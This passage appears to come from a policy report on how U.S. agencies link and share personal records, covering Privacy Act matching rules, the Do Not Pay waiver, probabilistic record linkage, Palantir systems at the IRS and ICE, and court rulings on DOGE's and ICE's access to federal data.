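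Some of these exclusions make sense. An investigator who had to publish a plan to match a suspect's records might warn the suspect. But the Act's verification and notice rules protect people only in a "matching program", so an exclusion removes those protections along with the paperwork. The nurse would then have to rely on whatever rights of notice and appeal the benefit program gives her.

### The waiver for payment checks

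The government has relaxed the matching rules most for Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that checks payees against other records before money goes out. By law, agencies must consult sources that include lists of people who have died, are in prison, or owe the government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* cites the Government Accountability Office's view that Do Not Pay is a "key resource" and that preventing improper payments is generally the most cost-efficient approach. Prevention can also help recipients, who may otherwise have to repay any excess.

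The U.S. Code's *Do Not Pay Initiative*, which Congress enacted in 2020, eases the rules for agencies that match records to prevent improper payments. A board has 60 days to respond to a proposed matching agreement. The agreement can cover several agencies and last almost three years, with renewals of up to three more years. It doesn't need a specific estimate of savings. For Do Not Pay itself, the head of the agency that runs the system can waive the requirement for a matching agreement, in consultation with OMB.

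President Trump ordered the Treasury to use this power in March 2025. That August, OMB's director, Russell Vought, set the terms in a memorandum, *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025). He wrote that Do Not Pay had "failed as a tool for comprehensive screening" and that agencies needed easier access to it. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) put the waiver into effect from September 10, 2025, to September 10, 2029. OMB had listed no newer memorandum on matching by late June 2026.

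The waiver covers a match only if its sole purposes are to prevent improper payments and recover money already paid. The match must also use a Do Not Pay database and involve the records of a single paying agency or of a state that runs a federally funded program. Benefits, medical care, grants and refunds are eligible, but salaries and travel are not. Agencies that meet these conditions don't have to apply for each match.

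Agencies still have to sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury that lists each data element and covers verification, security and the destruction of records. They must also notify Congress, publish a notice and allow 30 days for comments. Most importantly for the people in the files, agencies must verify matches independently and give each person a chance to respond.

But the new agreement doesn't have to include several things that a matching agreement must, such as a justification for the match or an assessment of the records' accuracy. It also doesn't expire after 18 months. Vought's memorandum gives Data Integrity Boards no role in approving the agreement, so the waiver appears to remove their chance to reject it. The boards must still review matches every year.

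The Office of Personnel Management announced a match under the waiver in August 2026, in a notice that Modern Action (2026) reproduced. The office will compare the records of retired federal workers with Do Not Pay before sending payments. If the Social Security Administration has mistakenly listed a living retiree as dead, the office must still verify the death and let the retiree object before it stops the pension. In this case the waiver seems to have removed a slow process and kept the protection that matters most. The risk is greater for less reliable data, because nobody has to assess its accuracy before matching starts.

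The Treasury's figures show how quickly this kind of checking can grow. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports that the share of federal programs with access to Do Not Pay rose from about 4 percent to 99 percent in a year. The number of records the Treasury screened rose from 641 million to more than 2.3 billion. The waiver doesn't account for all of this growth, because the Treasury also introduced a new process for verifying payments and did more screening for states. These totals also don't show how many matches were wrong. The law requires OMB to report to Congress each year on whether Do Not Pay has reduced improper payments and how often it turns up incorrect information. Those error rates would be a better measure of whether the waiver is safe than the number of records screened.

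### Data stores, trained models and open-ended queries

Congress wrote the 1988 rules for computer comparisons of two lists for a known reason. The rules are a poor fit for a standing data store, where an agency keeps copies of other agencies' files for future use. Copying a file is not a comparison, so filling the store doesn't require a matching agreement unless the agencies already intend to use the records for a covered purpose. If Social Security later compares its benefit records with a payroll file in its own store, it could claim the exclusion for an agency's own records. A judge might well reject that claim if Social Security had obtained the file for that comparison. The claim would be stronger if Social Security had received the file under a general instruction to eliminate silos.

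An agency can also leave the files where they are and look people up one at a time. The Department of Justice argues that such lookups are not matching, because the Act refers to comparing "systems" of records, not single records. It says this remains true when a SAVE user uploads many names at once, because the system checks each name individually. The argument makes some sense for a clerk who looks up one applicant, since clerks used to do much the same by telephone and requiring a board-approved agreement for that would be excessive. But a computer that makes a million single lookups produces the same list of hits as one that compares a million records in a batch. On the department's reading, engineers could take a program outside the Act by having the computer check names one at a time instead of in a batch.

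The statute's wording also weakens that argument. The definition covers comparisons of a system of records "with non-Federal records", a phrase the department's brief replaces with an ellipsis. A list of benefit applicants that a state uploads seems to fit that phrase.

The Act is harder to apply to a model trained on joined records. Suppose an agency links benefit and payroll files, trains a model to recognize people who hide their wages, and deletes the linked data. It might describe the training as research, which the Act excludes if nobody may use the specific data to decide individual cases. The finished model could then score each new claim using only the benefit agency's own file. The computer would not be comparing two systems at that point, even though the model had learned from both. The agency could argue that the score did not come from a matching program, so the matching rules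 don't require it to verify the score or notify the claimant. The claimant's lawyer could reply that the training was itself a matching program because the agency linked the files to enforce a benefit program's rules. OMB's guidance on AI may not settle the matter. As of January 2026, that guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

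An official might instead ask an AI system connected to both files to find anyone whose records look suspicious. This is plainly a computerized comparison, but whether it counts as matching depends on its purpose, and the official may not decide what to do with the names until after seeing them. If the purpose is to check benefits, the agencies need a matching agreement that lists every data element and the approximate number of records in advance, which is difficult when the AI system selects the data during the search. Searching without that agreement would break the rules unless an exclusion or waiver applied. If the official works in immigration enforcement and wants the names only to find people to deport, the same search needs no matching agreement.

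## How separate records are joined and put within reach of AI

Before an official can use an AI system to find suspicious people, engineers have to extract the records from their separate systems, clean them, work out which ones belong to the same person and link them. They then either store the joined records together or connect the systems that hold them. After that, officials can search the records, score them or ask a language model about them.

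### Extraction and cleaning

Data is easy to extract from a modern database. Agents in the IRS's Criminal Investigation division instead kept case material in Windows folders on their own computers, in shared folders at field offices and in locked filing cabinets, according to contract papers in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir's Super API for the IRS*. An agent in one city might not have known that a colleague elsewhere was investigating the same person, so the division had good reason to want a better system.

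When records are scanned or written in ordinary prose, a language model can pull out details, such as the address on a warrant, and put them in a standard format.

*The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* (Wagner and Layne, 2014), published by the Census Bureau, is an unusually full account of a federal linkage system. The system's software splits names and addresses into parts and standardizes them. It adds "William" to a record for "Bill" and blanks out joke entries such as "Queen of the House". Preparing a new kind of file can take days or weeks.

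Engineers also need a common description of what the fields in different systems mean. OrangeSlices' *IRS extends Palantir contract to finalize Data Ontology Mapping of IRS Infrastructure* covers a $1.5 million contract from April 2025, under which the data analytics company Palantir would finish mapping the "ontology" of IRS data. This kind of ontology lists the things that records describe, such as people, addresses and payments, and how they relate. It lets a program look up the retired nurse's income even if the user doesn't know which old system holds it.

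### Matching by Social Security number

The simplest way to link two files is to look for the same Social Security number in both. Because people mistype numbers and sometimes use other people's, the Census Bureau also checks that the name and birth date agree well enough with Social Security's records. This step alone confirmed 99.9 percent of the 53 million records in a federal file from 2011, and about 76 percent of the records in commercial files that had a number.

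The bureau then replaces the Social Security number with its own code, so its researchers can follow a person across files without seeing the number. The code protects people from a casual reader, but it links their records just as well as the number did.

Deleting Social Security numbers does not keep files apart. The 2010 census did not collect them, yet the Census Bureau's software assigned a personal code to 90 percent of the 312 million census records using details such as names, birth dates and addresses.

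### Matching without a number

Linking records by details that several people may share is called probabilistic linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard model in 1969, and it still generally comes out best in comparisons, according to Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*. The British Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains the two probabilities that the model needs for each field:

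- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

A field that agrees across two records adds a weight of log2(*m*/*u*), while one that disagrees adds log2((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. The weights are in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

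Suppose an immigration officer has the nurse's file from the 1980s, which has no Social Security number. He finds a Medicare record with the same surname and birth date but a different ZIP code. With some illustrative values, the weights are:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.6 |
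| ZIP code | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | −2.3 |
| Total | | | | about +18.8 |

A total of 18.8 bits multiplies the odds of a match by about 460,000. If the officer is searching the records of 300 million people, the odds that a given record is the nurse's start at 1 to 300 million, or −28.2 bits, and the comparison raises them to only about 1 to 650.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 300 million people, about 120 strangers would share her surname and birth date by chance but live in a different ZIP code. Her own record would show this pattern only about 18 percent of the time, so a record that does is roughly 650 times (120 divided by 0.18) as likely to belong to a stranger as to her.

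The same evidence would be much stronger in a smaller search. If the officer had a list of 10,000 people and knew the nurse was on it, the odds would be about 46 to 1 in favor of a match. Even in the national search, a matching ZIP code would raise the odds to about 6 to 1 in favor. If the first name also matched, and only one stranger in 200 shared it, the odds would pass 1,000 to 1.

An old address can be almost as useful as a current one for linking files. The Census Bureau keeps a reference file of more than 1.2 billion entries that combines Social Security records with addresses from other federal files. Each file that adds addresses makes the next one easier to link.

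Adding up the weights is only valid if the fields are independent, and often they aren't. Twins share a birth date, usually a surname and often an address, so the total overstates the evidence that their records belong to one person. Using a single value of *u* for all surnames also gives a match on a rare name the same weight as a match on a common one. Software can correct this by using the frequency of each name.

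Comparing every record with every other would take too long. Linking 300 million records to a reference file of 1.2 billion this way would take more than 11 years at a billion comparisons a second. Programs therefore compare only records that share a detail, such as the first three digits of a ZIP code, then repeat the process with a different detail to find matches they missed.

Finally, someone has to decide how high the total must be for two records to count as a match. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cutoffs, with people reviewing the pairs that fall between them. The Census Bureau normally uses one cutoff and no such review. Outside evaluators criticized this because moving a single cutoff reduces either false matches or missed matches only by increasing the other, but the bureau replied that its tests had gone extremely well. Britain's Ministry of Justice also uses a single cutoff in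 its *Splink Master Record*, which gives prison, probation and court records the same identifier when the probability of a match is high enough.

Links can also change as new data arrive. The Ministry of Justice (2026), describing its weekly linkage runs, wrote that running the software once was usually straightforward but that keeping repeated results "auditable and recoverable" was harder. An agency that acts on a link needs to be able to show months later why the software made it.

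### False links and missed links

Census Bureau researchers Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, tested the bureau's linking software on Medicare records it had already confirmed by Social Security number. They removed the number and linked the records again. When the software could use addresses, it chose the wrong person in only 0.005 percent of its links, or about 1 in 20,000. Without addresses, a search by name and birth date was wrong in 0.26 percent, which came to about 129,000 people.

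The error rate reached 6.6 percent in one search of commercial data, where half the values in the birth date fields were missing. Layne and colleagues caution that this rate exaggerates the usual risk, since few records normally get as far as that search. But the test used only records good enough for the bureau to have confirmed by number, and many files are worse. An agency that buys data from brokers may not be able to link it as accurately as Medicare records.

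Missed links can be more common than false ones. Schnell and Weiand built an artificial population of 80 million to test Germany's plan to replace its census survey with linked government registers. They set the software to avoid false links, and it made few, but in some plausible scenarios it missed between 500,000 and 1 million true links for each register. They estimated that resolving 450,000 such cases by hand, at 15 minutes each, would occupy about 66 people for a year.

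An official identity number would help join records, but someone first has to attach the right number to each old record, which is itself a linkage problem. When Germany tried to add tax numbers to its weapons register, it could assign one to only about 90 percent of the people listed.

A missed link in a census mostly affects the count, but in enforcement it can be more serious. If the software fails to connect the nurse's naturalization record to her Social Security number, an official may conclude that she never became a citizen.

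### Three ways to connect the records

Once engineers can link the records, they have to decide where to keep them. They can copy everything into one agency's store (a central copy) or connect the systems and fetch records on request (a hub with live queries). They can also have each agency run the calculation on its own files and send out only the results (federated analysis).

| | Central copy | Hub with live queries | Federated analysis |
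|---|---|---|---|
| Data that leave the source agency | Whole files or large extracts | Records that answer a query | Totals or other results |
| People who can see individual records | Anyone the new holder admits | Users the source agency lets in | Each agency's own staff |
| What the logs can show | The source agency sees one bulk transfer, and only the holder can log later searches | Both sides can log each query | Each agency can log every calculation |
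| Main Privacy Act duties | An exception for the transfer, and usually a notice for the new system of records | An exception for each disclosure, and a matching agreement for some comparisons | A need to know for the staff involved, and an exception if the results identify anyone |

A central copy may be easier to justify in law than its critics would like. Brookings describes how one agency could announce a new system of records for preventing fraud, while every other agency published a routine use allowing it to send in its files. Whether all those disclosures were compatible with the records' original purposes could be disputed. The agency holding the data would also need appropriate safeguards, and a store of everyone's records would attract hackers and foreign governments.

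Copies are also hard to take back. In January 2026, officials at Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, sent Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) a file on millions of people that went beyond what a judge had allowed. ICE passed the data on to Palantir, according to court filings described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). ICE was supposed to delete the file, but in July it found that half a dozen users still had copies. An ICE official told the court that the agency had "technological difficulties" confirming that it had found every version.

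With a hub, the source agency can refuse a query or cut off a user. SAVE, for example, checks names against Social Security records through such a connection. But a hub protects people only if somebody limits the queries, because an officer can save any records the hub returns.

Federated analysis reveals the least and suits questions about groups, such as how many veterans also receive a housing benefit. It is less useful to an investigator who needs a name. America's Datahub Consortium's *NCSES NCHS PPRL Final Project Summary Report* (2025) describes a federal pilot that compromises between these designs. A contractor linked records using encoded tokens in place of names, then removed the tokens before analysts could study the linked data in a secure environment.

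### Search, scores and language models

A search box finds records and a score sorts them, while a language model lets officials ask for what they want in ordinary words.

Suppose an officer types, "Where does this woman live now?" A language model turns the question into a database query, other software runs it, and the model writes an answer from the records returned. Nobody has to train the model on the records beforehand, so an agency can add one to an existing hub or store fairly quickly.

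Which records an officer can reach through the model depends on whose permissions the software uses when it runs the database query. If it uses the officer's, the model can fetch only what he could already open. If the model has its own account with access to everything, he can use it to reach files the agency has closed to him. An auditor would need a log of the query and the records it returned, because the officer's question alone doesn't show what he saw.

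### Palantir's work for the tax agency

The IRS's Criminal Investigation division has used a Palantir system called Lead and Case Analytics since 2018. The IRS's privacy assessment, *Lead and Case Analytics* (2024), describes the system as a single platform for data analysis that uses Gotham, a Palantir product for investigators.

The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) uses contract records to describe Palantir's system for the IRS, which combines tax returns, bank statements, health insurance data and reports from the Treasury's financial crimes unit. It can map a "network of people" through their calls, texts and emails. The IRS has paid Palantir more than $130 million for the system.

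Financial crime is a strong case for joining records, since money launderers spread transactions across many accounts so that none looks odd on its own. But a map of a suspect's contacts also includes people nobody suspects. If the nurse's nephew were under investigation, she could appear on the map because of her phone calls to him.

The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the division has turned toward investigating left-leaning groups. The contract records describe what the software can do, but they don't show that agents have used it to investigate those groups.

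A newer project covers more of the IRS. HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract records, lists a September 2025 order worth up to $14.2 million for an interface to make IRS data "easily accessible to any app". The Treasury said the interface would support federal employees and make them more efficient. HigherGov also lists a March 2026 order for a platform to detect fraud and analyze compliance.

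These orders concern one agency's data, so they don't by themselves give other agencies access to tax returns. Section 6103 still forbids most such disclosures. But the interface removes a practical obstacle to them, so preventing them depends more on the law.

### Tools that rank addresses for immigration officers

Palantir has run ICE's case management system since 2014. Agents can use it to search linked systems for a person's schooling, relatives, jobs and phone records, according to *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. In April 2025 ICE signed a $30 million contract to extend the system into a platform called ImmigrationOS. According to contract documents, the platform will help ICE choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own and manage deportations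 from start to finish.

Another Palantir tool, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), helps officers find people and has operated since June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that commercial language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and that officers review the resulting leads before acting on them. The department first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact" AI but then decided it wasn't, reasoning that the AI produces only addresses and is not a main basis for enforcement decisions.

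According to the user guide described in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the tool shows officers a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. The score uses data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. It does not appear in the inventory entry.

The department's reasoning is too narrow because an address determines whose door officers knock on, even if it doesn't determine whether the government may deport someone. An officer who relies on the score also runs two separate risks, that the linked record belongs to someone else and that the right person has moved. If each link were 95 percent certain and each address 90 percent certain, officers would have the right home for the right person only about 86 percent of the time. Families at the other addresses would meet armed officers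 because of a computer error, even if someone had reviewed every lead.

There is also a dispute about whether ELITE ranks places as well as people. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reported that ICE uses the app to find areas where many people it might detain could live. Feng and Stanley add that agents testified in court that the app shows how many people in a location have an "immigration nexus", a term broad enough to cover naturalized citizens, possibly including the nurse.

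Palantir (2026) rejected this account in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The company wrote that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant to pick out places where many people might live. Both accounts could be partly right, since a map of individual targets also shows where they cluster. The testimony is better evidence than the letter of how officers use the tool, but the letter better shows what Palantir intended.

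ICE has also bought a Palantir program that uses generative AI to summarize, sort and translate tips from the public. This program and the address extraction in ELITE are the best-documented uses of language models on ICE's records. Both are narrower than a chatbot that answers questions from every agency's files.

Palantir's immigration work now extends beyond ICE. Mathews (2025) reported in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* that the company had begun building a platform for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles citizenship applications and had referred dozens of people to ICE since September of that year.

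### Is there a master database?

The evidence that the government is building one database on everybody is weaker than the evidence for the systems above. 404 Media summarizes reports by WIRED and CNN that DOGE was building a "master database" to find immigrants and that Palantir was involved. A member of Congress relayed a whistleblower's account that the database would use data from Social Security, the IRS and the health department. According to Brookings, a White House spokesperson confirmed to The Atlantic that DOGE was combining data from different agencies but didn't say which data.

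Some critics go further than this evidence allows. Harper writes in *Trump Wants to Put You in a Massive, Secret Government Database* that the administration is on its way to a central database, fully searchable by AI, on every resident. Harper's organization, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, is suing for the reports that agencies wrote about their data-sharing rules, which might help settle the question. 404 Media reports that Just Futures Law is suing separately for unredacted Palantir contracts and the agreements under which agencies share data with ICE.

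Palantir denies working on "any master database project to unify databases across federal departments". It says that nobody has asked it to consider building one and that each customer's software is legally, technically and operationally separate. It also says that any sharing between departments follows the Privacy Act and written agreements, and that a permanent log records everything users do on its platforms.

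No contract or agency document described here contradicts the denial. But EFF calls it a "red herring", with some justification. Palantir says in its own letter that its role in ELITE is to integrate Homeland Security data with limited data from other departments. This is consolidation, even if it covers only some records and serves one agency. Several separate systems, each joining the files one agency wants, could expose the nurse to much of what people fear from a master database.

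The log is a safeguard, but it covers only activity on the platform. ICE sent Palantir the Medicaid file through a Microsoft Teams chat.

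## The legal routes used to open federal records since 2025

Agencies must release records before engineers can join them. In *Executive Order 14243*, Trump (2025) told agencies to release far more records, but only within existing law. Government lawyers have therefore had to find legal grounds for each new use, and opponents have challenged these grounds in court.

### What the executive order requires

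The order, dated March 20, 2025, tells agency heads to give "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" to officials chosen by the president or the agency head. Its stated purpose is to find and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse, and agencies must allow records to be shared and consolidated for that purpose. The order doesn't apply to the Executive Office of the President, so the White House can send officials to read agencies' records without giving access to its own.

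Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered sharing. Within that time, they also had to review their data-access regulations, including system of records notices, and tell OMB which ones should be dropped or changed.

The order also tells agencies to secure "unfettered access to comprehensive data from all State programs that receive Federal funding", including data that outside companies store. States run Medicaid, food aid and cash assistance largely or partly with federal money, and hold applicants' names, addresses and immigration details. A separate clause gives the Secretary of Labor the same access to unemployment records.

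Each of these commands applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and a closing clause repeats this limit. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, noted in Axios' *New Trump order pours gasoline on DOGE's data quest* that an executive order can't override a law passed by Congress. The order therefore doesn't entitle an immigration officer to see a tax return that section 6103 protects.

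The order does remove many lesser obstacles. An official who once refused a request by citing an office manual must now find a statute or regulation that forbids the disclosure. Some of those manuals probably slowed agencies down without protecting anyone, but others may have contained the only written rules on who could open a sensitive file. The order treats both kinds alike, and according to Axios it adds no security requirements to make up for the wider access. Woelfel also pointed out that Congress and agencies created many of the existing protections to prevent fraud.

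Immigration enforcement soon became a main use of the shared records, although it doesn't appear in the order. The EFF article *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes three waves of consolidation: first DOGE's access to agency systems, then transfers to ICE, and then attempts to purge state voter rolls. It calls all three unlawful, but court rulings have been more mixed.

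### Treating newcomers as an agency's own staff

The need-to-know exception covers only an agency's own staff. DOGE, which Trump created on January 20, 2025, to modernize government technology, wanted access to agencies' records for people who had never worked there. The Social Security Administration solved this by making them its staff. Its eleven-member DOGE team consisted of five special government employees, a type of temporary appointee, and six people on loan from other agencies.

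*American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes how DOGE staff gained access to the agency's records. It is the appeals court's ruling in the lawsuit over that access. DOGE staff asked for "unprecedented" access, including to records with names attached. A standoff followed, career officials resigned, and a new acting head of the agency granted the request. The agency's systems hold Social Security numbers, bank account numbers, tax information and medical histories.

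The government argued that the team needed the records to detect fraud and modernize the agency's systems. On appeal, it mainly argued that nobody is injured when one government employee looks at a record instead of another. Because the plaintiffs did not object to ordinary Social Security staff seeing their members' files, the government questioned how access by a few more employees could cause harm.

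Two unions and a retirees' group, together representing seven million people, sued in February 2025. They argued that giving DOGE raw personal records was unlawful even if nobody misused them. On March 20, the day Trump signed the order on silos, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland temporarily barred DOGE from seeing personal records.

On April 17, Judge Hollander replaced that ban with a preliminary injunction, which protects people until the judge decides the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, says she also ordered DOGE to delete any records it held that identified people. The team could still use anonymized data if its members were trained and vetted, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

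On April 30, the Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, refused to suspend the injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE's access exceeded that of all but the "most experienced and trusted SSA employees", as Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) reports. The breadth of that access is central to whether the exception applies, because a person who needs to find fraud in one program doesn't obviously need everyone's records in every program.

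The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on June 6, 2025, over the dissent of three justices, letting the team use the records until the appeals ended. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in dissent that the government had not shown that waiting for the appeal would cause irreparable harm. By August, Judge Hollander was telling lawyers, in effect, that it was too late to prevent the team's access.

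### Two different majorities

On April 10, 2026, the full Fourth Circuit voted nine to six to vacate the injunction. A different but overlapping group of nine judges agreed that the plaintiffs probably had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring a lawsuit.

Judge Toby Heytens, writing for the court on standing, compared the access to intrusion upon seclusion, an old legal wrong that covers opening someone's mail or examining their bank account, even if the intruder tells nobody. He gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the janitor in the same office, which injures the patient even though the psychiatrist and janitor share an employer. The example answers the government's main argument, but it assumes that DOGE's staff had no right to see the records, a question still undecided in the case.

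Six judges disagreed about standing. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) quotes Judge Julius Richardson, who wrote that targeted snooping differs from "generalized access to a vast database". An earlier panel of the court had similarly described each person's data as one row among many millions. Anyone with access can find the retired nurse's row in seconds by typing her name, although perhaps nobody opened it.

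The same six judges voted to vacate the injunction, mainly because they thought the Supreme Court's earlier order bound them. Heytens and two others also voted to vacate it, but their reason was that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, since a court could later award damages or order the government to destroy the data. The government could therefore proceed, although none of the nine had to decide whether DOGE's access was lawful.

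In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act allows damages only for proven financial loss. The nurse would probably have no loss to prove if a DOGE employee only read her file. An order to destroy the data would help her more, if the agency knew where all the copies were.

### The government corrects its account

On January 16, 2026, while the appeal in the Social Security Administration case was pending, the government told Judge Hollander that several of its earlier statements to her had been wrong or incomplete. A lawyer for the plaintiffs sent the filing to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). Steve Vladeck, a legal scholar, counted six material misrepresentations in the record, five from agency declarations and one from a Justice Department brief.

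Between March 7 and 17, 2025, members of the DOGE team used links to share data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not tell what they had shared or whether the data were still on the servers. A team member also emailed Homeland Security an encrypted file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, copying a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Department of Labor. The agency did not know whether either had the password.

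One team member searched personal records on the morning of March 24, four days after Judge Hollander ordered a halt. The agency cut off the team's access around noon. It later gave two members new access while her order was still in force. One never used it, and the agency didn't know whether the other had seen personal records.

Another disclosure was that a political advocacy group had asked two team members to analyze state voter rolls. The group hoped to find fraud and overturn election results in some states. One of the team members signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group as a Social Security employee, without the agency's approval. Emails suggested that the group may have wanted the rolls matched to Social Security data, but the agency had found no evidence that the group received any. The agency referred the matter for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which limits federal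 employees' political activity.

The government deserves some credit for reporting these problems itself, and much of the conduct came before the judge's order. But her decisions in 2025 rested partly on sworn assurances that the agency controlled and tracked access to its systems. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but held that an appeals court must judge an injunction on the evidence the trial judge had at the time. Judge King, in dissent, would have used the corrected record.

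*Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) reopened the case in April and allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents and testimony. It also notes a Washington Post report that a whistleblower had accused a former DOGE member of taking Social Security data to a new job. The government replied that the newspaper had not confirmed the claim. Judge Harvie Wilkinson, one of the six who sided with the government on standing, warned against treating it as established.

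The government tried to stop the inquiry through the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order* (2026), which argued that the dispute was over because every member of the DOGE team had left the agency and DOGE's temporary organization would expire on July 4. The motion cited *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) for the rule that a court must dismiss a case when it can no longer give any useful relief. That precedent partly helps the other side, because the Supreme Court let that case proceed on the ground that a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies.

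The agency also argued, more persuasively, that the plaintiffs had sued over the decision to grant access, while most of their questions were about what DOGE did afterward. The plaintiffs may have to amend their complaint before they can win any relief for misuse. Hollander (2026), in *Order*, nonetheless refused on June 26 to withdraw permission for the inquiry. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* describes the inquiry as one into allegations that DOGE flouted her orders. She has not yet made a final ruling on whether the access was lawful.

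### DOGE's access at other agencies

In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote in New York went further, ruling that the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal workers, broke the Privacy Act when it gave DOGE staff broad access to those records. The ruling weakens the argument that an agency can satisfy the need-to-know exception just by putting people on its staff list.

The plaintiffs in the OPM case still want DOGE to delete any copies it has of federal employees' data, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that no further relief is necessary, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

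The government has done better in other cases. In 2025, three judges in Washington refused early injunctions in similar suits because they saw no irreparable harm. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied unions a judgment without trial in their case against the Department of Labor and other agencies (*Order*, 2026). That September, another judge dismissed the states' challenge to DOGE's work at the Treasury. In *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState, Moore attributes the dismissal to the end of the program and a lack of evidence that DOGE had withheld payments.

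Claims for money may continue after the program ends. In August 2026, a proposed class action by federal employees over the sharing of their data with DOGE survived another government challenge, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

Under the need-to-know route, an agency can grant access in a day, but a court may take more than a year to decide whether the staff needed the records. By then the staff may have left, and it may still be unclear who has copies.

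### Using an exception in the tax law

Immigration officials could not join the IRS's staff to look for addresses, so they used the exception in section 6103 that allows written requests in criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Each request must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the criminal law at issue and why the information is relevant.

In April 2025 the Treasury, which oversees the IRS, signed an agreement with Homeland Security to use this exception. The agreement covered people under criminal investigation, including for staying in the country after a final deportation order. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

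The government has a reasonable argument from the text of the law, because Congress did not exclude immigration crimes from the exception and willfully ignoring a final deportation order can be a crime. Opponents reply that an agency must supply an address to make a request, so Congress could not plausibly have intended the exception for finding addresses. They also doubt that ICE was conducting more than a million criminal investigations. If it wanted the addresses for ordinary deportations, which are civil proceedings, the exception would not apply.

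The government won the first court challenge to the agreement. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington denied immigrant rights groups' request to block it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026. Both courts thought the groups were unlikely to show that the agreement broke the law.

A second lawsuit challenged what the IRS actually did and had the opposite result. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the sharing in November 2025 and found the following February that the IRS had illegally shared confidential taxpayer information. Gibson (2026), in *'Without the person's consent'*, connects the February ruling to the wider dispute over immigration officers' use of federal records. According to a Courthouse News summary reposted by lamplighter (2026) in *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful*, the IRS committed more than 40,000 violations and turned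 over addresses even when ICE submitted random numbers in place of a ZIP code.

Requiring the requesting agency to supply an address helps the IRS confirm that it has found the right taxpayer. If the nurse's nephew has a common name and ICE submits it with an invented ZIP code, the IRS could send officers a stranger's address. The requirement also forces investigators to learn something about a person before they open that person's tax file, which makes it harder to search everyone's files.

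On September 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Judge Kollar-Kotelly's injunction (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The three judges were unanimous (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). They found that the coalition that sued had standing and that the IRS-ICE data-sharing arrangement probably violated the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

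The two appeal rulings can be reconciled. An agreement can be lawful on paper if it commits the agencies to following section 6103, and officials can still break the law by answering requests that don't meet the section's conditions. ICE could presumably try again with proper requests about particular suspects, but while the injunction lasts, it can't send the IRS a long list of names and receive addresses in bulk. The injunction is preliminary, though, and it came after the August 2025 transfer.

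### Records that states collect

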